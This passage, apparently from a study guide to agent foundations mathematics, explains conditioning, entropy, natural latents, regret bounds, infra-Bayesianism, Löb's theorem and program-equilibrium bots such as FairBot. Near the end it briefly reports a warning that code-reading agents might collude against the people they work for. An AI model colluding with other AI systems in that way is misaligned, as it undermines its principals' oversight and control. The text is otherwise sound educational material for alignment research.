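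The general definition requires only that the new quantity depend on nothing outside the σ-algebra and have the same average as the original over every set in it with positive probability. It never divides by the probability of the evidence, so it also works when that probability is zero. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and someone announces that it is exactly 0.7. Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for the probability of heads. The general definition instead requires a function of the announced number whose average over any range matches the frequency of heads for coins whose chance of heads lies in that range. The announced number is such a function. For instance, coins with chances between 0.6 and 0.8 land heads 70% of the time. Rescorla proves in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* that this way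 of updating is the only one that avoids a sure loss in the learning situations he considers.

These terms let us state martingale convergence exactly. As the flips continue, the agent's belief tends to the belief it would hold after seeing the whole infinite sequence. The proportion of heads in that sequence tends to 0.5 for one coin and 0.8 for the other, which is enough to identify the coin, so the agent's belief tends to 0 or 1, whichever is correct.

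### Measuring information

Information theory needs much less machinery when there are finitely many possibilities. The *entropy* of a random quantity *X* measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A flip of the fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a flip of the biased coin has 0.72 because its result is easier to guess. H(X | Y) is the entropy of *X* that remains, on average, after learning *Y*. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the reduction, H(X) − H(X | Y). The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it has. One flip leaves 0.927 bits on average, so it provides only 0.073 bits of information about the coin. After a hundred flips, less than 0.006 bits remain.

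The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) measures how badly a distribution *Q* describes data that come from *P*:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. For example, each flip of the fair coin provides an average of 0.322 bits of evidence against "biased", while each flip of the biased coin provides an average of 0.278 bits against "fair". Mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of two quantities and the distribution they would have if independent.

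KL divergence also lets us say precisely how an agent's predictions approach the truth. The expected divergence between a coin's true chances and the agent's predictions, summed over infinitely many flips, is at most log₂(1/p), where p is the prior probability the agent gave to the true coin. If p is 1/2, the total is at most 1 bit, so the agent can't keep making large errors forever.

The two-coin example also shows what *conditional independence* means. A head on the first flip raises the probability of a head on the second from 0.65 to about 0.685, because it suggests that the coin is biased. Once the agent knows which coin it has, the first flip tells it nothing more about the second. A *Bayesian network* represents this with arrows from the coin to each flip and none between the flips. The joint probability is then a product with one factor for each variable, given the variables that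 point to it:

P(coin, flip 1, flip 2) = P(coin) × P(flip 1 | coin) × P(flip 2 | coin)

Causal models also describe what happens when someone intervenes on a variable, and some decision theories use this. Wentworth's *Study Guide* calls them the main language for turning intuitions about the world into Bayesian models and recommends Judea Pearl's books on them.

### A current example: natural latents

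Two agents can make the same predictions while using quite different concepts. This matters for alignment because people usually describe what they want in their own concepts, which an AI system might not share. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another agent's.

In their set-up, Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the connection between the observations with a *latent*, a variable that they do not observe directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. She has one exactly when Λ is a *natural latent*, which means that it satisfies two conditions:

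- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone determines Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Bob's latent only has to satisfy mediation. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be strings of two random bits that share their first bit and are otherwise independent. The table compares three candidates for Λ, with all values in bits.

| Candidate for Λ | I(X₁; X₂ given Λ) | H(Λ given X₁) | H(Λ given X₂) |
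|---|---|---|---|
| The shared first bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All of X₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the shared bit meets both conditions. A constant is trivially redundant, since it can be recovered from either variable, but it explains none of the connection between X₁ and X₂. A copy of X₁ explains the connection but includes a private bit that can't be recovered from X₂.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, we can calculate Alice's latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two calculations are too. But they always give the same answer, and independent quantities can only always agree if they are constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, if every mediating latent Bob could choose determines Alice's latent, then X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone, since each of them mediates.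 This is the redundancy condition.

Real examples usually satisfy the conditions only approximately. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known, so temperature is an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in mediation by KL divergence and errors in redundancy by conditional entropy. One of their examples is a coin whose chance of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The second batch determines which side came up more often in the first to within 0.058 bits on average. Their theorem guarantees that the coin's chance of heads determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits, twice the error for the second batch.

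The guarantee requires a natural latent, which many pairs of observations lack, and it requires Alice and Bob to agree already on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. In the two-coin example, "which coin" mediates between two single flips but is far from redundant, because each flip leaves 0.927 bits of uncertainty about it. It comes close to satisfying both conditions between two batches of a hundred flips.

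A weaker definition allows a latent to contain some noise. For example, the shared bit together with an unrelated coin flip counts as a "stochastic" natural latent, although neither string determines the flip. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, there is also a "deterministic" one (the kind in the table) that is nearly as good. Their 2025 paper, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gave a proof, but one step was invalid. A new proof appeared in August 2026.

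*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred and Jeremy found the flaw after working through the proof for about 20 hours. They then searched numerically for counterexamples, and in the worst case they found, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. One idea they had for a new proof was to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. A commenter ruled this out with a counterexample that needed no mathematics beyond a few entropies. It uses longer versions of the strings in the table, for which all three of those latents have large errors and the shared bits have none.

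### Which books for which purpose

For *reading* work on natural latents, finite probability, entropy and Bayesian networks are enough. Wentworth recommends reading at least chapters 1–4 and 20 of Jaynes, which cover the rules of probability, basic hypothesis testing and model comparison. For information theory, Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* singles out chapter 2 of *Elements of Information Theory* by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas, which defines entropy, KL divergence and mutual information. Wentworth uses the same book as a reference but knows of no really good source on information theory. He advises readers to try another book if they find themselves working through a lot of analysis.

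Jaynes is poor preparation for papers about agents that learn forever, because he deliberately avoids measure theory and treats infinite cases as limits of finite ones. Durrett is better for these papers, but a newcomer will need to read the first chapter, on measure theory, before the chapters Kosoy recommends.

*Choosing a problem* takes less technique than this, but it requires knowing the theorems' assumptions. Someone who knows that convergence depends on realizability can ask whether any proposed guarantee requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. Working small cases by hand, as in the table, is probably better practice for this than reading further into Durrett.

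How much you need to know to *prove* something new depends on the problem. Results about long-run learning usually need Durrett's material, while the conjecture about natural latents can be stated entirely with finite sums, yet it went unproved for more than a year. Alfred and Jeremy thought one of their failed approaches might work for someone "more comfortable than us at manipulating information-theoretic inequalities". More measure theory would not have made them more comfortable with those inequalities. The exercises in Cover and Thomas are a more direct way to learn to work with them.

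## What does learning theory add?

Martingale convergence guarantees that a Bayesian's beliefs eventually settle down, but doesn't limit how long that takes. Learning theory is the study of how much data and computing time a learner needs, and how much loss it incurs, before it does nearly as well as the best available rule. It also suggests a way to test whether an agent has learned a fact. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes checking whether the agent's behaviour is optimal given that fact.

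### How many examples are enough?

Suppose a learner has to separate spam from other email. It has a finite class *H* of possible rules and receives *m* labelled emails, drawn independently from the same source. Assume that some rule in *H* never makes a mistake, a condition called realizability. The learner picks any rule that fits all *m* examples. The goal is for that rule to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of future emails.

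A rule with an error rate above ε gets any one example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets all *m* right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). This is no more than δ whenever

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If it takes 20 bits to write down a rule, there are 2²⁰ rules, or about a million. For an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. The bound is then (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05, so 370 examples are enough. Rules of 40 bits would need only 647, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

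The bound covers the number of examples needed but not the computing time. About 2,900 examples would be enough for 200-bit rules, but no computer could try all those rules one by one. Computational learning theorists therefore also study whether there is a faster way to find a good rule.

Without realizability, the learner can only aim to come within ε of the best rule in *H*. The standard argument then gives a sample size of 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε², or about 15,300 examples with the same numbers. Computation can get harder too. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points to natural problems of this kind that are easy with realizability but intractable without it.

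### Learning from advisers

The emails came independently from a fixed source, which is rarely true of an agent's data. The *exponential-weights* algorithm doesn't need this assumption. In each round, *N* advisers each recommend an action, and the learner follows one of them. It then sees the loss each recommendation would have caused, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner starts with equal weights that add up to 1 and picks advisers at random in proportion to their weights. After each round, it multiplies every adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number. This update is Bayes' rule with e^(−η × loss) in place of the likelihood and without the final rescaling.

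*Regret* is how much worse a learner does than the best policy in a comparison class, which here means the best single adviser. Let L be the learner's expected total loss over *T* rounds and L* the best adviser's total loss. At the end, the total weight is at least the best adviser's share, e^(−ηL*)/N. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, also shows that a round with expected loss ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), so the total ends no higher than e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Together these give

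L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2). With 10,000 rounds and 16 advisers, the bound is about 118 in total, or 0.012 per round.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the algorithm but can't predict its random picks. But it only limits the learner's loss relative to the best adviser's, so if the best adviser loses 9,000, the learner may lose 9,118.

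The proof also uses the losses of advisers the learner ignored. In a *bandit* problem, the learner sees only the result of the option, or "arm", it chose. If the arms are unrelated, regret over T rounds with N arms grows roughly as √(TN). With 2²⁰ arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 102,000, which is useless as a guarantee because the learner can't lose more than 10,000. If the learner could see every arm's result, the bound would be 263.

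### When actions have lasting effects

In these problems, the current choice doesn't affect later options. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) removes this restriction. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a reward r(s, a). The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A planner that knows the probabilities and rewards can find the best policy by solving the Bellman equation, a fixed-point problem. A learner has to discover the probabilities and rewards by acting, and its regret is the best policy's expected total reward minus its own.

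Some mistakes make low regret impossible. Suppose there are two possible environments. In one, going left on the first step brings a reward of 1 on every later step, while going right brings 0 forever. In the other, the directions are swapped. If the learner goes left with probability *p*, its regret after *T* steps is (1 − *p*)*T* where left is the good choice and *pT* where right is. The two regrets add up to *T*, so at least one is *T*/2 or more. The learner finds out which environment it is in after the first step, but it can no longer change its rewards.

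Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake like this a *trap*. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the same example, with Heaven and Hell as the destinations, and describes traps as a big open problem for both theories. A Bayesian agent can still choose the direction that its prior favours. This policy is the best on average over the prior, but it comes with no guarantee of good performance in the environment the agent faces.

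Most regret bounds for MDPs assume there are no traps. Kosoy objects that the real world has them, since a person who jumps off a cliff can't undo it. With traps, even approximating the best policy for a given prior is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient algorithm exists. This holds even when the prior covers only a few deterministic hypotheses. One approach she suggests is to start with actions known to be safe, use them to discover more, and compare the agent only with policies that stay within that growing set.

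Even without traps, an environment with a short description can take an extremely long time to learn. Kosoy describes a terminal that rewards the agent only for entering the right password and lets it try again after each failure. Guessing a 20-bit password takes about half a million attempts on average. The spam learner chose among the same number of possibilities with 370 examples, because each email tests every rule at once, while a failed login rules out only one password.

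### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Each of these learners started from a limited list of hypotheses. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed using every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more weight on the simpler ones. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, on some fixed universal computer. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings can't be compressed much. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of *n* bits can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

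*Solomonoff induction* gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), discards programs whose output contradicts the data, and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. Suppose a random process μ generates the data, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The process then has a prior weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). The earlier bound of log₂(1/p) on the total divergence therefore comes to about K(μ) bits, which also limits the squared errors:

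Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ)

Here Mₜ and μₜ are the predicted and true probabilities that bit *t* is a 1, given the bits before it. If K(μ) is 1,000, the sum over all time is at most about 347. The expected number of predictions that miss the true probability by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 34,700, however long the sequence.

Marcus Hutter's *AIXI* extends this to an agent that acts. Its hypotheses are programs that take in actions and return observations and rewards. At each step AIXI keeps the programs that match its history, weights them by length, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. Kosoy uses AIXI as the starting point for her agenda and frames most of the agenda's problems as shortcomings of AIXI.

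No program can compute K(x), Solomonoff's predictions or AIXI's choices. To find K(x), we would have to know which shorter programs eventually print *x*. Some programs run forever, and the halting problem means we have no general way to tell which. We can run all programs side by side and find shorter and shorter ones that print *x*, but in general we can't know when to stop looking. Solomonoff's predictions and AIXI's choices depend on the same information. Limiting the programs' running time can make the agent computable, but Kosoy said in an interview with Will Petillo that it usually remains far too slow.

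These theories also leave the agent outside its world. Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a finished string, and Solomonoff's predictor predicts a sequence that its predictions don't affect. AIXI acts on its world, but it models that world as a computer program, and AIXI is not computable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. AIXI also measures simplicity in terms of its own observations. Kosoy points out that the laws of physics are simple when written in terms of particles and fields, but would be very complicated as equations for the colours at each point of someone's retina.

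### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Computable agents face a similar difficulty, because an embedded agent can't model its whole world. The truth can be missing from an agent's hypotheses even in a simple game. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class *H*. As Kosoy and Pathak explain, a strategy that learns to do well against everything in *H* may not itself belong to *H*. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a natural class that contains its own learners is the *grain of truth problem*. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution based on "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, which may themselves consult the same oracle. Kosoy objects that every agent must use the same oracle, as if someone had coordinated their designs.

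Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how badly a Bayesian can do without realizability. The learner assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* flips, it gives the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails alternate, the prediction settles near 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best any fixed bias can do. If the coin instead gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on, the predictions never settle. After 1,023 flips, the learner gives heads a probability of about 1/3, just before a run of 1,024 heads. At the end of that run, it gives heads a probability of about 2/3, just before a run of 2,048 tails.

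A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that a learner always has to be able to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose a learner must identify which of two functions it is querying. Given a network, one function returns the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner that can choose the network needs only one query. If it chooses *n* points that are all linked, the first function returns *n* and the second returns 1. A reply called such cases contrived. The example does show that identifying a hypothesis can be much easier than computing it, but an agent that has to plan would still need to know what the function returns for other networks.

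### Judging a hypothesis by its worst case

Kosoy and Alex Appel set out a different response in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). In *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, "every other bit is 0" gives no probabilities for the remaining bits, so it corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which every other bit is 0. This set is a *credal set*, which is a non-empty set of distributions that is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and closed (it contains its limits). The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest.

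For example, suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. Taking an umbrella gives a reward of 5 in any weather. Going without gives 10 in sun and 0 in rain.

| Chance of rain | Expected payoff with umbrella | Expected payoff without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.4 (midpoint) | 5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 |

In the worst case, taking the umbrella is better, by 5 to 4, but an agent that used the midpoint would leave it behind, because going without scores 6 and taking it scores 5. If the chance of rain does average 0.4, the cautious agent gets 1 less per day on average. Worst-case reasoning is easier to justify when something in the world responds to the agent.

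Gelb gives an example. Omega, who is good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega asks one of them, and the other player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to whether he would get it right, so the bet looks good to him. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong, so his expected loss is about 48 cents (0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10). Ingrid's credal set covers every way Omega might choose the question. Any bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she refuses. Bob could protect himself by allowing for a link between his answer and the question, but he would have to accept what Gelb calls an odd causal structure.

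An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn which credal set is right. An agent that knew the chance of rain was between 0.2 and 0.6 could guarantee 5 a day, while one that knew it was between 0 and 0.3 could guarantee 7 by going without an umbrella. An agent that doesn't know which range is right can try to earn nearly as much as the guarantee for the true range. In the "robust bandits" that Kosoy and Pathak study, regret is the gap between this guarantee and what the learner earns. The chance of rain can change from day to day within the true range, so the learner never has to predict it exactly.

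*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved that regret can be kept to about √T for a large class of these problems, but gave no efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the arms and outcomes are points in two balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. Their first version had regret of order T^(2/3), and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used their notes to reduce this to √T, up to logarithmic factors. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes lie in a simplex (a generalised triangle) instead of a ball, because finding the best arm is then hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis.

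Credal sets also have uses outside agent foundations. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses them when the source of a learner's data may change, and derives results for finite hypothesis classes that generalise the classical bounds.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they call the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for simple problems in which the state never changes. In one test, two arms gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally gave a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior put this figure at 1% had a median regret of about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent had 9.6, as did a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian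 agent had 39.6 and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had 0.4. Worst-case reasoning therefore led to much less regret than a badly wrong prior, but more than a correct prior when risky worlds were rare.

### Why the general theory needs functional analysis

Credal sets are enough for a single decision, but they can lose information when the agent updates. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with two environments. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments. It should say "tails" when the coin lands tails, so it only has to decide what to say when the coin lands heads. The table gives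 the expected payoffs before the flip.

| Plan if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should therefore plan to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent updates each environment separately by Bayes' rule. Each answer then earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. To fix this, the agent has to remember how much it expected to earn from the coin landing tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it also leaves the probability of heads at one half instead of rescaling it to 1, it gets back the figures in the table. A hypothesis is therefore a set of pairs (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a measure whose total need not be 1 and *b* is the expected payoff from events that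 did not happen.

With one coin flip, this takes only arithmetic. But an agent that acts forever has infinitely many possible histories, and the measures on them form an infinite-dimensional vector space, so this requires functional analysis.

The theory first needs a topology to define closed sets, because this requires saying what it means for distributions to converge. Suppose two environments behave identically for a billion steps and then differ completely. Their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is as large as possible. But they are close together in the *weak topology*, which compares the averages of continuous payoffs, as they should be for an agent that will mostly experience the first billion steps. The weak topology also ensures that a worst case exists. A continuous function always reaches a minimum on a closed and bounded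 set in finitely many dimensions. This can fail in infinitely many dimensions, but it holds in the weak topology for sets of distributions over histories if there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step.

Functional analysis also gives a second description of a credal set, by the worst-case expected value of each payoff. In the umbrella example, a ticket that pays 10 in sun has a worst-case value of 4, and one that pays 10 in rain has a worst-case value of 2. Together they pay 10 for certain, which is more than 4 + 2. Ordinary expected values always add up, but worst-case values are only concave, which means that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the same mixture of their separate values. The Hahn–Banach theorem implies that these worst-case values, taken over all continuous payoffs, determine the credal set exactly. Researchers can therefore translate results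 about concave functions into results about sets, and the reverse. A similar correspondence holds for sets of pairs.

Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* singles out four chapters of Erwin Kreyszig's functional analysis textbook, which run from metric spaces to the Hahn–Banach theorem. A newcomer can put them off for a while, because Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm works in finitely many dimensions and Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses only credal sets until its fifth part. Kosoy and Appel now recommend Gelb's sequence over their own, which they say has obsolete notation and is not designed for teaching.

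## How much logic and computability is needed?

The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, which is why no computer can implement AIXI. A similar argument about proofs limits what an agent can prove about itself, and agent foundations uses logic mainly to study those limits.

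Suppose someone has written a program H that always solves the problem. H takes the text of a program and an input, and returns "stops" or "runs forever". We can then write a program D that takes the text of any program *p* and uses H to check whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H returns. H is wrong in this case, so it can't exist.

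Logicians call this kind of argument *diagonalization*. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each cell shows whether the row's program stops on the column's text. Given any program's text, D does the opposite of what that program's diagonal cell shows, so D differs from every program in the table, even though the table includes all programs.

### Proofs about proofs

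*Peano arithmetic* (PA) is a formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a program can check any proof.

Kurt Gödel found a way to use PA to express facts about sentences and proofs, although PA has no words for them. We can encode any string of symbols as a number, as computers do. Checking a proof is then a calculation with numbers, which PA can describe. For any sentence P, the sentence □P means "some number encodes a proof of P in PA".

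The halting problem shows that PA must leave some questions open. Suppose PA proved every true sentence of the form "program *p* never stops" and no false ones. We could then run *p* while searching through all PA proofs for one that *p* never stops. Eventually, either *p* would stop or the proof would turn up, so we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So if PA proves no false sentences of this kind, there are programs that run forever but that PA cannot prove run forever. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

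Further results need sentences that refer to themselves. The *diagonal lemma* states that for any property F that PA can express, there is a sentence S for which PA proves

S ↔ F(S)

Here ↔ means "if and only if", and F(S) means that the number encoding S has property F. The construction of S starts with formulas that contain a blank, such as "*x* is even". Let fill(*x*) be the number of the sentence made by putting *x* in the blank of formula number *x*. The formula "fill(*x*) has property F" also has a number, *g*. Putting *g* in its blank gives the sentence "fill(*g*) has property F", which is S. By definition, fill(*g*) is the number of S, so S is true exactly when its number has property F. Programmers use a similar trick to write programs that print their own text, and one general theorem about fixed points covers both.

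The provability operator □ obeys three rules, known as the *derivability conditions*:

1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
2. PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. PA proves □P → □□P.

Condition 1 holds because a proof is a finite object that PA can check. Condition 2 holds because a proof of "if P then Q" followed by a proof of P gives a proof of Q. Condition 3 means that PA can carry out the reasoning behind condition 1. Verifying condition 3 takes by far the most work.

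The formula □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. Anyone who trusts PA believes this for every P, but PA proves the formula only when it already proves P. This result is *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Assume that PA proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". PA proves each line of the following table.

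| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Condition 1, applied to half of line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Condition 2, with line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Condition 2 again, with line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □L → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → P | Line 6 and the assumption □P → P |
| 8 | L | Lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □L | Condition 1, applied to line 8 |
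| 10 | P | Lines 7 and 9 |

The assumption is needed only at line 7. Lines 1 to 6 hold for any P at all, including false ones.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let P be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. If PA proved this sentence, by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is. The same holds for any theory that includes PA and has axioms a program can list.

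### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code.

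A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then renaming a single variable would make two copies defect against each other. It could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. A program called FairBot avoids both problems by cooperating if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defecting otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. Their definitions give A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. At first sight, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit these equations. Löb's theorem settles the matter in four steps:

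1. By conditions 1 and 2, □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), where ∧ means "and".
2. By the definitions of the two programs, (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Together, these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, so both programs cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show this. The result depends on which proof the programs search for. If each defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same four steps would show that both defect.

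As long as PA proves no falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and two FairBots can cooperate even if their theories are incompatible. For example, one that uses PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent".

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They point out that one could describe a person with a cold as playing a prisoner's dilemma against the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and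 a stronger theory proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The stronger theory is PA+1, which is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that PA lacks this proof would show that PA is consistent, which PA can't do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. With PA+1, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

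No program does best against every opponent, since for any program someone can write an opponent that cooperates with all programs except that one. The set-up is also artificial, because it assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly and that there is no limit on the length of proofs. A real program could search only up to some length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to such limited searches, and Andrew Critch published a version of the result in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Levine notes that the outcomes of some pairings are still conjectures, and warns that agents able to read each other's code might also collude against the people they work for.

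### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when PA proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but is much better at finding proofs. It can't predict the successor's actions, so it can't check them one by one in advance. It would like to argue in general that the successor will act only on proofs of safety, that what PA proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

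The middle step requires PA to prove □S → S for every available action, where S means "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA can do this only if it proves that every available action is safe. This creates the *Löbian obstacle*, where a single action that PA can't prove safe makes the general argument fail, even though the successor would never take that action.

One way around this problem is to give the first agent a stronger theory, PA plus every sentence of the form □P → P. This agent can trust a successor that uses PA. But that successor can only trust agents with a weaker theory in the same way, so the theories get weaker with each generation. According to Soares, one of the partial solutions MIRI favoured was Benja Fallenstein's infinite descending sequence of sound theories.

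Too much trust also causes problems. In Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox*, an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure of this, so it doesn't press the button today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. An early system for reasoning about its own probabilities, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, turned out to be unsound for a similar reason.

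The Löbian obstacle is a theorem, but it applies only to agents that must justify their trust with a proof in their own theory. People trust arithmetic, and colleagues who use it, without such a proof. Soares says that MIRI studied proof-based agents because proof was the best model of abstract reasoning available without a working theory of logical uncertainty. The obstacle is therefore a good reason to look for other grounds for trust, but only weak evidence that none exist.

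### What provability logic adds

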